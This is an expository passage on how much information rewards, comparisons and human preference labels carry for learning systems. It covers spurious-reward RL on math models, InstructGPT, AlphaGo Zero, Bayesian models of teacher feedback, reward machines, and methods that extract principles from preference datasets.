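If rewards mostly pick out abilities a model already has, the model might improve even when the rewards carry no information about the right answers, as long as training happens to push it towards something it does well. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found such a case in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Before their training, it solved 49.4 per cent of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 test. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding answers by coin toss raised it by 21.4, and rewarding only particular wrong answers, which the model itself had often produced, raised it by 24.1.

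Much of the gain came from writing Python code more often. The untrained model wrote code in 65 per cent of its solutions, although it could not run it, and was right more often when it wrote code. Random rewards raised that share above 90 per cent. Forcing every solution to open with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training, so a good part of the improvement amounted to a single choice between two ways of working.

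Rewards assigned by coin toss cancel out on average, so they shouldn't favour either style. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a feature of the algorithm that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 per cent growth, it never restrains a token that already has a 90 per cent chance, because that probability can't grow by 20 per cent, but it does restrain a token with a 1 per cent chance. Over many updates, habits that were already likely become more likely. When they switched clipping off, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by luck.

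Other researchers doubt that the models got better at mathematics. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on competition questions written after its training data ended. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a likely reason. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60 per cent for 54.6 per cent of the problems, against 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the same model was trained on newly generated arithmetic and improved steadily only with correct rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipping has too little effect to matter, and that stronger models gain because they give fewer wrong answers that random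 rewards could reinforce.

*Checking the Checkers* does not settle the dispute. Under each of these explanations, though, whatever improved the score was already in the model before the first reward. It matters whether that was a way of working or a stored answer, because a stored answer is useless on a new problem.

Random rewards can also do harm. When Clay and colleagues used them to train a version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 100 mathematics questions, its score on school-level problems fell from 86 to about 32 per cent. Their explanation is that repeated training on a narrow set of questions makes a model more confident in whatever it already tended to do, which helps only if those tendencies were mostly right.

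Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used random rewards to measure how much ability a model already has that training can bring out. They took copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its training and gave each copy 500 steps of reinforcement learning on synthetic arithmetic problems, with rewards that were either correct or decided by coin toss. Neither kind of reward helped copies from early in pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5 per cent of new problems. Correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. Just after mid-training began, the model solved 13.5 per cent, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

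That last average depended heavily on luck. Four of the eight runs produced nearly all of it, and across twelve copies from mid-training the average effect of coin-toss rewards ranged from a gain of 26.8 points to a loss of 11.8. The jump from 2.5 per cent to above 80 with correct rewards is stronger evidence. It also shows that a low success rate is a poor guide to what a model has already learned. Two copies that both started out solving 3.5 per cent of the problems reached 8.5 and 55 per cent in their best runs with the same correct rewards.

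In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. With coin-toss rewards, the best run still rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no run got above 23 per cent. Since the rewards and the questions were both meaningless, the instruction must have pointed the model to the right ability.

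In experiments like these, a researcher who trains eight times and keeps the best run can let in extra information, because choosing that run uses the correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing among $N$ finished runs adds at most $\log_2 N$ bits about which answers are correct, so at most three bits for eight runs. This bound doesn't limit the gain in score, because one bit is enough to choose between a perfect run and a useless one. The robot that needed three bits to find the warehouse rule likewise used them to choose among eight candidates it already had, so the bits didn't have to supply the content of the rule.

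### Instructions in French

An earlier and better-known case, with human judges, is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that brought learning from comparisons to general-purpose assistants (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some of 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses carries at most 18.5 bits, so all the rankings together carried at most about 600,000 bits. They probably carried much less, since two contractors agreed on a comparison only about 73 per cent of the time.

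More than 96 per cent of InstructGPT's training material was in English, and little of it concerned code. But when someone asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, InstructGPT wrote one, while GPT-3 produced more story prompts. InstructGPT also answered questions about what a piece of code did. Ouyang and colleagues took these results as a sign that the model had generalized the notion of following instructions.

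That looks like reuse, the hardest of the tests for a concept, but the evidence is thin. The researchers showed hand-picked prompts, did not measure how often the model succeeded, and noted that it often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. The written answers came before the rankings, so the result can't be due to the rankings alone. GPT-3 could already do these tasks if the prompt was worded carefully enough, so the contractors didn't teach it French or programming. They probably made it much more likely to treat a request as something to carry out, and that tendency applied in French because the model's French and English were already connected.

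### Where AlphaGo's new moves came from

The record of game-playing programs counts against this view. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, partly with a move that astonished the commentators. A network trained on human games estimated the chance that a human would play it at about one in ten thousand. The following year AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, from wins and losses against itself, and beat the 2016 version by 100 games to nil. It is hard to explain this play if rewards only pick out what a learner already has.

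AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which adds up to 320,000 simulations in a game of 200 moves. The network then learned to predict the moves that this search favored, so computation gave it a detailed training signal at every move, in addition to the one bit from the game's result. The search could find a strong move that the network had rated unlikely, and training on that move then made the network rate it as likely.

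A person couldn't replace the automatic scoring in Go. The backflip took 900 comparisons, but scoring the Go games would take 4.9 million judgments. At the pace of the contractors who compared robot clips, that would be two to three and a half years of full-time work, and nobody can judge a game of Go in five seconds.

AlphaGo Zero's designers also didn't need rewards to convey what they wanted, because they wrote the rules of Go into the program, and those rules determine who has won. The rules also determine the best move in every position, although finding it takes an enormous amount of computation. Mao and colleagues similarly argue that a mathematics problem with one correct answer already contains that answer in Shannon's sense, but a model may lack the ability to extract it. Language models can gain some of that ability from automatic rewards. On the new arithmetic problems in *Reasoning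 or Memorization?*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards came to outperform the best of sixteen attempts by the original model.

AlphaGo therefore shows that rewards can produce new behaviour, but not that a few judgments can convey an unfamiliar concept. A warehouse manager who wants the robot to avoid "anything that would upset a customer" has no program that computes this. With such a program, the manager would hardly need to give feedback by pressing keys. A reward model trained on the manager's judgments would add to them only what it learned in pretraining.

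### Selecting a concept and transmitting one

Feedback selects a concept when the learner could already represent it and gave it a reasonable prior probability, so that a few judgments raise it above its rivals. Feedback transmits a concept when the judgments themselves have to supply its content. Both follow the same formula and differ only in degree, since the learner needs more judgments when the concept's prior probability is lower. Judgments can transmit even a completely arbitrary rule about the warehouse clips, but the learner then needs all 256 judgments.

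Most of the successes above are hard to interpret because nobody knows which concepts the learner started with. An experiment could address this by teaching a concept that the learner certainly lacks. Four yes-or-no features of a load make 16 kinds, and the experimenters would toss a coin for each kind to decide whether it counts as a "dax". One group of learners would get feedback from a program that marks a clip bad when a dax passes the electronics shelf. Another group would get the same clips, judged by the familiar rule about liquids. Before giving any feedback, the experimenters would ask the learners many times to guess the teacher's rule. How often the learners guess each rule would give a rough estimate of its prior.

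The dax rule must take at least 16 bits to learn, whatever the learner, because only the feedback contains the results of the coin tosses. If learners need a handful of judgments for the familiar rule about liquids and dozens for the dax rule, they learned the familiar rule quickly by selecting a concept they already had. A third group would make the comparison cleaner. These learners would first read a definition of "dax" that doesn't mention the shelf, then get exactly the same feedback as the first group. If they learn the dax rule about as fast as learners pick up the rule about liquids, the difference in speed came from having the concept, not from some oddity of the clips.

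Clay and colleagues came close to this design when they taught some models the film line in advance, but repeating a line leaves no new cases to test. With the dax, the experimenters can use the van-loading task to ask the robot to keep every dax away from the laptops. A learner that had only memorised which clips were bad would not know how to do this. If the first group succeeded, judgments alone would have taught the learners a new concept.

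## Inferring a rule from rewards and comparisons

A learner can infer a rule from a few judgments only if it can treat them as evidence. To do that, it needs a model of how likely a teacher with a given rule in mind would be to reward the last action, punish it, or do nothing. The learner can then consider several candidate rules at once and use each reward or punishment to update how probable each rule is. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has no such model, so it learns to collect reward without inferring what the teacher meant by it.

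### Rewards as incentives and rewards as signals

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, asked which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. Suppose an owner wants a dog to follow a path to the house, and gives it a biscuit for every step towards the house. A dog that takes each biscuit as a sign that the step was right learns the route, but a dog that only wants biscuits does better by walking back and forth along the path and never going in. On a four-step path, going straight home earns four biscuits, while twenty steps of pacing earn ten. This pattern is called a positive reward cycle. An owner who thinks of biscuits as incentives would get rid of it, for example by rewarding the dog only when it arrives.

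In three sets of experiments, people taught virtual dogs, some of which were learning algorithms that responded to the feedback. The participants strongly tended to use rewards and punishments as signals. Ho and colleagues describe a learner suited to such teachers with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \;\propto\; P(\pi^*)\prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is a policy the teacher may be trying to teach, and $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$. The learner starts with its prior for that policy. For each step $i$, it multiplies this value by the probability that a teacher with this target would have given feedback $f_i$ to action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. It then rescales the results across policies so that they add up to one. People seem to interpret punishment in a similar way when they think about its effects. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles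 of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something.

The last factor of the formula is the difficult one, because people's feedback depends on more than the action in front of them. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the worker punished or praised the dog by moving a slider between −50 and 50. For two episodes, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog took a safe detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest safe route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour, but the feedback on its first step depended on how the dog had behaved before. The average was 9.8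 for the bad dog, −18.3 for the alright dog, and −10.8 for the good dog.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage function:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it simply follows its current policy $\pi$. The other term, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and goes back to that policy afterwards. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. Choosing the middle route has an advantage of +1 for a dog that usually takes the worst route and −1 for a dog that usually takes the best. For a dog that always takes the best route, taking it again has an advantage of zero, which fits the observation that teachers stop praising what a learner already does reliably. The fit is only rough, because a dog that repeats its usual detour also has an advantage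 of zero, yet people punished it.

The algorithm in that paper, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), uses each signal to make the last actions more or less likely. It taught a wheeled robot five behaviours from noisy camera images. But it adjusts a policy without inferring the task, so it offers no obvious way to carry a lesson over to a different task. A learner that infers the task can do this, but it depends on its model of the teacher. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) point out in *How to talk so AI will learn* that if the learner's model of the other person is wrong, its inferences will be wrong too. For example, a learner that assumes teachers praise only the best possible step would take praise for the detour as evidence against the yellow square.

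### When silence is informative

Teachers often do nothing after an action. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built a model of the teacher that covers silence as well. The teacher first decides whether the action was right, and gets this wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. If the action seems right, the teacher rewards it or stays silent, with probability $\mu^+$ of silence. If it seems wrong, the teacher punishes it or stays silent, with probability $\mu^-$ of silence. This gives six probabilities:

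| Teacher's response | If the action is right | If the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu^+)$ | $\varepsilon(1-\mu^+)$ |
| Punishment | $\varepsilon(1-\mu^-)$ | $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu^-)$ |
| Silence | $(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$ | $\varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$ |

For a learner weighing two tasks, what matters is the ratio between the columns. For rewards and punishments the silence rates cancel out, and the ratio depends only on how often the teacher makes mistakes. For silence, subtracting the right-hand entry from the left-hand one gives

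$$(1-2\varepsilon)(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

This is zero when $\mu^+ = \mu^-$, so the learner should ignore silence if the teacher is silent equally often after right and wrong actions. It is also zero when $\varepsilon$ is one half, because the teacher is then guessing. A dog trainer who hands out treats and rarely scolds has a low $\mu^+$ and a high $\mu^-$. If these are 0.1 and 0.9, and the trainer misjudges one action in ten, a missing treat raises the probability that the action was wrong from 0.5 to 0.82.

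Teachers do differ in this way. Loftin and colleagues classified 227 training sessions from two online studies. In 125 of them, the teacher responded to more than half of the right actions but fewer than half of the wrong ones. In 93 the teacher usually responded to both, in 6 only to wrong actions, and in 3 to neither. A learner that already knows the right action in some situations can estimate the silence rates from how the teacher responded there, so it doesn't have to know the teacher's habits in advance.

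### Learning commands from reward and punishment

In 2014 a group that overlapped with these two combined the model of the teacher with a model of language. The system in MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues (2014), *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, carries out much of Turing's proposal, since a trainer uses rewards and punishments to teach a simulated robot what commands mean. It works as follows:

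1. The designers supply task templates with blanks in them. The experiment used two: the robot is in room ___, and object ___ is in room ___. In a home with three rooms and two chairs, filling the blanks gives nine possible tasks.
2. The trainer types a command in English. A statistical translation model estimates how probable that command would be as a translation of each task's description in symbols, such as "blockInRoom", "isYellow" and "isRed". From this the robot calculates how probable each task is. Before training, the links between words and symbols are arbitrary.
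3. The robot plans how to carry out the most probable task and takes a step.
4. The trainer rewards the step, punishes it or does nothing, and the robot updates the probability of every task with Bayes' rule. If another task is now the most probable, the robot switches to it.
5. When the session ends, the system pairs the command with every possible symbolic description, weights each pair by its final probability, and retrains the translation model on all the pairs so far.

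The researchers set both silence rates to 0.7 and the error rate to 0.1. Suppose the trainer asks the robot to go to the red room, and the robot thinks the command is equally likely to mean the red room or the green one. It sets off towards the green room, and the trainer punishes it. If the task is the red room, the step was wrong and the probability of a punishment is $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$. If the task is the green room, the step was right and the probability is $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$. So

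$$P(\text{red room} \mid \text{punishment}) = \frac{0.27 \times 0.5}{0.27 \times 0.5 + 0.03 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

The robot turns round, and if the trainer rewards its first step towards the red room, the odds rise from 9:1 to 81:1, or nearly 99 per cent. Under these settings, silence would have left the odds unchanged. When right and wrong are equally likely, each response carries 0.53 bits of information, but the trainer responds to only three steps in ten, so the average step carries about 0.16 bits.

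The feedback only identifies a room. The robot connects the word "red" with the colour because "red" appears repeatedly in commands that lead to red rooms, while "go" and "room" appear with rooms of every colour. After training, the most likely word for the red-room symbol was "red", with a probability of 0.33, and the most likely word for the symbol for being in a room was "go", with a probability of 0.51.

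Training consisted of seven commands, and the robot interpreted four correctly before getting any feedback on them. MacGlashan and colleagues attributed the first of the four to luck. The other three were commands to take an object to a room. There was only one object to move, so the robot could succeed without knowing the word for it.

The test afterwards was more demanding because it used combinations the robot had never seen. The robot had trained with a blue chair, a purple bag and a yellow bag, and was tested with a purple chair and a blue bag. It could have learned that "chair" means blue and "purple" means bag, since those meanings fit all the training commands about objects. In that case, "take the purple chair to the green room" would have sent it to the blue bag. It took the purple chair, and it also got the other four test commands right. So this small experiment did separate the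 intended meanings from some alternatives.

The researchers then repeated the training with a trainer who could only punish, changing $\mu^-$ to 0.05 and leaving $\mu^+$ at 0.7. If the error rate stays at 0.1, one silent step now raises the probability of a task in which that step is right from 0.5 to 0.85. The average step carries about 0.47 bits, three times as much as before, even though the trainer has only one key instead of two. The robot misread only the first and third commands, so the trainer gave no explicit feedback in the other five sessions. It passed four of the five tests and corrected itself on the last after one punishment.

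The only trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the system worked. *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback* (Peng, Loftin and colleagues, 2015) reports a later trial of a similar system with 30 online workers and three fixed commands. The virtual dog learned 90 per cent of the tasks, and two thirds of the workers taught it all six of theirs. The study did not test whether the dog could interpret new commands afterwards.

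These workers also behaved differently from the teachers in the earlier studies. In about four fifths of the training runs, they responded to fewer than half of the right actions and fewer than half of the wrong ones, partly because the dog often did the right thing unprompted. Of the 30 workers, 26 changed their habits at least once, usually by staying silent more often when they repeated a task. A model with fixed silence rates doesn't allow for such changes. A learner that had learned to treat silence as disapproval might abandon a task just when its teacher was satisfied.

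The designers supplied much of what the robot needed, including the two task templates and the symbols for colours, shapes and rooms. The simulation told the robot which symbols applied to which object, and the robot learned which English words go with these symbols. It could not have learned a task outside the two templates, because such a task had a prior of zero. It also had to plan for every possible task, which quickly becomes impractical in a larger home.

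### Rules that depend on the past

Both templates describe where things should end up. Many rules also concern what happened earlier. Suppose the warehouse manager wants the robot to keep to one side of the aisle on each trip. Left or right doesn't matter, as long as it doesn't change sides, because people need to know where to walk. On every trip the robot passes two points. Let $l_1$ and $r_1$ be the rewards for keeping left and right at the first point, and $l_2$ and $r_2$ the rewards at the second. The manager needs $l_1 + l_2$ and $r_1 + r_2$ both to be higher than $l_1 + r_2$ and $r_1 + l_2$. But

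$$(l_1 + l_2) + (r_1 + r_2) = (l_1 + r_2) + (r_1 + l_2)$$

Whatever rewards we choose, the two good trips together earn exactly as much as the two bad ones, so the good trips can't both earn more than the bad ones.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are many such tasks. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state. In a grid where the state is the agent's position, no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" if any of the four directions is acceptable. Some of the other counterexamples matter less, such as one discussed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), where no reward can rank one of two policies above the other because they differ only in a state that neither ever reaches.

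Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that either constructs a suitable Markov reward or establishes that none exists. It assumes that the designer knows the environment completely, that the environment has finitely many states, and that policies are deterministic. When they applied it to randomly chosen tasks in tiny environments, nearly every setting had some tasks that no Markov reward could express. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. So a reward function that captures a manager's rule in one warehouse may fail in the next, and there may be no reward function that captures the rule in both.

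The same algebra applies to learning from comparisons, because Christiano and colleagues' reward model scores each step and adds up the scores. A manager could compare thousands of clips and always prefer the robot that stays on one side. Those comparisons would contain the information needed to infer the rule, but the reward model could not represent it unless a single observation showed which side the robot had used earlier.

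The remedy is to give the reward function a memory. A reward machine is a small chart of states with arrows between them. Each event moves the machine along an arrow, and the reward depends on the arrow as well as the event. Four states are enough for the aisle:

| Current state | Robot keeps left | Robot keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Start of trip | On the left | On the right |
| On the left | On the left | Rule broken |
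| On the right | Rule broken | On the right |
| Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken |

The designer can write such a chart by hand. The harder problem is to infer it from feedback.

### Inferring the chart from rewards

In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) had an agent learn the reward machine and the behaviour together. The agent starts with a guess at the reward machine and practises as if it were correct. Whenever the rewards in an episode don't match the guess, the agent stores that episode. It then looks for the smallest machine that fits all the stored episodes and practises with that as its new guess. The preference for small machines works as a prior, since a large enough machine could memorise every episode.

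In one test, a simulated car had to reach a destination while obeying a traffic rule. On an ordinary road it had to stop for exactly one time unit at each crossing, and on a priority road it was not allowed to stop at crossings. It received a reward of one if it arrived without breaking the rule, and zero otherwise. The car learned the best behaviour within 100,000 steps, or 1,000 episodes, while two other methods still scored close to zero after up to two million steps. A single reward for each journey was therefore enough to teach a rule with several parts. The car already had detectors for stopping at a crossing, being on a priority road and arriving, so it had to learn how these events combine but not how to recognise them.

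The method comes with a guarantee. It will almost surely find a machine that gives the correct rewards on every sequence of events that can actually occur, provided that episodes last at least

$$2^{|M|+1}(|A|+1)-1$$

steps, where $|M|$ is the number of states in the environment and $|A|$ the number of states in the true machine. It may need unlimited practice to get there. The required length is also enormous. Another experiment used an office with 108 squares, for which the formula demands more than $10^{32}$ steps per episode. The researchers used 1,000, and the agent still learned the best behaviour. Finding the smallest machine is computationally hard as well (the underlying yes/no question is NP-complete), so the experiments used a faster method that lacks the guarantee. The good results are therefore evidence about these particular tasks, and the theorem doesn't explain them.

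In a typical run, the car's machine differed from the one the designers had written, but both gave the same rewards for every journey possible on that map. They could give different rewards if somebody built a new road.

### Inferring the chart from comparisons

In that experiment, the agent had to wait for informative episodes to come up during practice. In *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) let the learner query a teacher instead. Their algorithm, REMAP, adapts an earlier algorithm by Angluin, in which the learner queries the value of each sequence of events directly. In REMAP, the learner presents two sequences, and the teacher says which is better or that they are equally good.

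REMAP keeps a table of sequences, with an unknown for the value of each, and asks the teacher for comparisons until it can sort them all. Whenever the teacher calls two sequences equally good, REMAP replaces their two unknowns with one. If two sequences get matching results for every continuation in the table, REMAP treats them as leading to the same state, so it can build a chart of the states without knowing any actual values. A constraint solver then finds values that fit all the comparisons, and REMAP proposes the finished machine to the teacher in an equivalence query. If the teacher gives a counterexample, they must also give its correct value, and REMAP then extends the table and tries again.

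For a true machine with $n$ states and $k$ possible values, REMAP needs at most $n + k - 1$ equivalence queries. If no counterexample is longer than $m$ events, the number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to $mn^2\ln(mn^2)$. The aisle rule has four states, two values (acceptable and not) and two kinds of event, so REMAP would find it after at most five equivalence queries. If no counterexample is longer than three events, its table would contain at most 228 sequences. The trend that Hsiung and colleagues measured implies about 260 comparisons for a table of that size, only slightly more than the 228 questions needed to ask for the values directly.

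That is still a lot of questions for such a small rule. There are $2^{20}$ ways to draw a chart with four states, two arrows out of each and a mark of "acceptable" or "not" on every state, so 20 bits would be enough to identify the right one. REMAP needs more partly because it isn't given the number of states, and partly because it fills in a whole table instead of choosing the most informative comparison each time.

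The equivalence queries are a bigger obstacle for human teachers. Few warehouse managers could look at a chart, decide whether it matches what they want in every possible case, and produce a counterexample if it doesn't. The researchers therefore analyse a version in which the teacher tests each proposal on randomly chosen sequences. The teacher would need about 2,500 tests over five proposals to be 95 per cent sure that the final machine is wrong on at most 1 per cent of sequences. At five seconds each, the tests would take about three and a half hours. The 1 per cent limit also applies only to sequences drawn the way the teacher samples them, so the machine could still be wrong about a dangerous situation that rarely occurs.

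In experiments with 14 simulated tasks, such as fetching coffee and post and taking them to a particular room, the exact version always found the right machine, and the sampling version found it more reliably as the number of tests increased. The teacher was a program that never contradicted itself. The guarantee depends on that consistency, and human judges, like the contractors who ranked responses for InstructGPT, often disagree. If one comparison in ten were wrong, a teacher of the aisle rule would make about 26 mistakes. A single mistake can spoil the result, because if the teacher calls an acceptable trip and an unacceptable one equally good, REMAP merges their unknowns and loses the distinction it was supposed to learn.

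## What people's preference labels have been found to contain

A learner can extract no more about a teacher's intent than the teacher's judgments contain, so it helps to examine those judgments separately from what any particular agent learns from them. REMAP's teacher was a program that applied one rule without error. The preference labels that companies use to train language models come from thousands of people who often disagree, seldom have a precise rule to follow, and rarely explain their choices. Several groups of researchers have nevertheless searched such labels for rules and concepts.

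### Turning choices into written principles

In a training method called constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by following a list of written principles, the constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgments and look for the list. They define the problem as

$$\arg\max_{c}\,\{\text{agreement}(p_o,\,p_M(c))\ \text{ s.t. }\ |c|\le n\}$$

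Here $p_o$ stands for people's original choices, and $p_M(c)$ for the choices that a language model $M$ makes when it follows constitution $c$. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match, and $n$ is the largest number of principles allowed. A good constitution is thus a compressed version of the labels, a few sentences from which a reader could rebuild most of the choices. The search works as follows:

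1. A language model looks at one comparison at a time, together with the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups near-identical principles and keeps one from each group.
3. The language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant.
4. The program drops principles that don't help to predict people's choices, or that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of comparisons. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong ones and keeps the top $n$.

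A first test used 30 comparisons made up to follow three arbitrary rules: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The principles recovered from these comparisons often came close to the original rules. There is no particular reason a language model would produce a rule favouring lemon, so that rule must have come from the labels.

Human judgments were harder to test because language models already agree with most of them, which leaves a constitution little to add. So the researchers reversed every label in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons with four annotators each. Without a constitution, GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, matched 27 per cent of the reversed labels. With a constitution derived from 65 comparisons, it matched 66 per cent of the reversed labels on 65 others. When the researchers used 324 comparisons to derive the constitution and another 324 to test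 it, GPT-4o matched 34 per cent without the constitution and 61 per cent with it.

That is a large improvement, but a constitution with the single principle "choose the worse response" would have done better, because a model that matches 27 per cent of the reversed labels would match about 73 per cent if it always did the opposite. The experiment therefore shows that labels can overrule a model's existing preferences, but gives little evidence of how much detail they contain. The results without the testing and filtering steps are more informative. Agreement fell on every dataset, and on the reversed labels it was no better than chance, so the language model could supply plausible principles but needed the labels to select among them.

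With very few labels, the selection is unreliable. Findeis and colleagues wrote personal constitutions for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. One user had made nine choices and the other twelve, and each constitution fitted its own user's choices much better than the other user's. But there were too few choices to hold any back for testing. On average, one in 512 arbitrary rules would fit nine yes/no choices by luck.

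The researchers also tested suspicious principles on about 13,000 human comparisons. The principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted 57 per cent of the relevant choices in Chatbot Arena, though people there probably didn't intend to reward padding. Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle can fit the choices without being the reason people made them, and that several constitutions may fit equally well.

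### Listing the differences before looking at the choices

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) identify how the two responses in each pair differ before they use the preference labels. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder is then trained to represent these differences with 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair. A language model is given five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a description of the feature, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results match the feature's values. Finally, a regression uses the labels to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a response's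 chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

If both responses in every pair are equally polite, the labels can't show whether people prefer politeness, no matter how many are collected or who the annotators are.

Across five datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672. AUC measures how well a predictor ranks cases, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A reward model trained directly on the labels reached 0.766. On average, the features captured 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but the figure ranged from 93 per cent for Chatbot Arena to 30 per cent for HH-RLHF, a collection of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of the remainder may depend on the prompt, which the features ignore even though whether an answer is correct can depend on the question.

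For one dataset, annotators had explained their choices in writing. A language model compared 5,000 explanations with the four features active in each pair of responses, and 60.4 per cent mentioned at least one of them, against 33.3 per cent for four inactive features picked at random. The result shows that the list of features contains many of the properties people care about. It doesn't establish that a label can be used to identify which of the four decided the choice, because the active features depend only on the two responses, and the comparison ignored whether the annotator liked or disliked the property.

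A feature that predicts people's choices well can still suggest the wrong reason for them. In the same dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In the examples, people had asked for help with outfits for a formal event or with building a website, and got a lecture on sustainability. "Penalise sustainability" fits these labels well, but "stay on the subject" is probably closer to what the annotators meant. The two rules would favour different responses to a question about recycling.

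A learner does pick up the preferences these features describe. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because the other response supplied the harmful content. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on the data from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent on a safety test. Guessing gives 25 per cent.

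Pooled labels can also hide the fact that people judge by opposite rules. Annotators in one dataset strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but the researchers estimate that 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. Jokes made a response more likely to be preferred in the Reddit data but less likely in HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on a mixture of such datasets could learn a compromise that matches nobody's preferences.

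Repeating the method with a different random starting point gave similar features, so the list isn't arbitrary, but it isn't the only good one. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten statements from their method with the top ten from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. In separate regressions, 43 of their 50 features and 28 of the other method's 50 principles predicted choices reliably. With both lists in the same regression, 34 features and 21 principles still did, so each list contained something that the other missed. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) divides up preferences in another way, using a reward model made of 20 specialised parts. Its groupings scored higher for coherence of meaning than those from Movva and colleagues' method. The labels clearly contain regularities that people can read, but those regularities can be worded in many ways.

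### Concepts in odd-one-out choices

These methods rely on a language model for the words. Psychologists have recovered concepts from people's choices without a language model. In their task, people see pictures of three objects and pick the odd one out. They don't name a category or say what makes the other two alike. In 2020, Martin Hebart and colleagues used 1.46 million such choices about 1,854 objects to recover 49 dimensions that people can interpret.

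The model gives each object $i$ a list of scores $x_i$, one for each dimension. It predicts that people will leave objects $i$ and $j$ together, and remove $k$, with probability

$$P(\{i,j\}\mid i,j,k)=\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot x_j)}{\exp(x_i\cdot x_j)+\exp(x_i\cdot x_k)+\exp(x_j\cdot x_k)}$$

The product $x_i\cdot x_j$ is large when both objects score highly on the same dimensions. The formula works like Bradley and Terry's, with three possible pairs in place of two clips. The scores can't be negative and most must be close to zero, so each dimension tends to group objects that have something in common. According to *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, an early account of this work, the dimensions were highly reproducible and reflected what objects are, what they are for and how they look. A later version has 66 dimensions, and *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived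 object dimensions in the human visual system* gives "animal-related", "red" and "round" as examples. The approach also works for materials. *Core dimensions of human material perception* derived 36 dimensions from 1.8 million judgments of 600 photographs.

A choice among three options carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, so 1.46 million choices carry at most 2.3 million bits. People judged roughly one in seven hundred of the about one billion possible triplets of the 1,854 objects. The model can predict the rest because it needs only about 91,000 scores, rather than a separate answer for every triplet.

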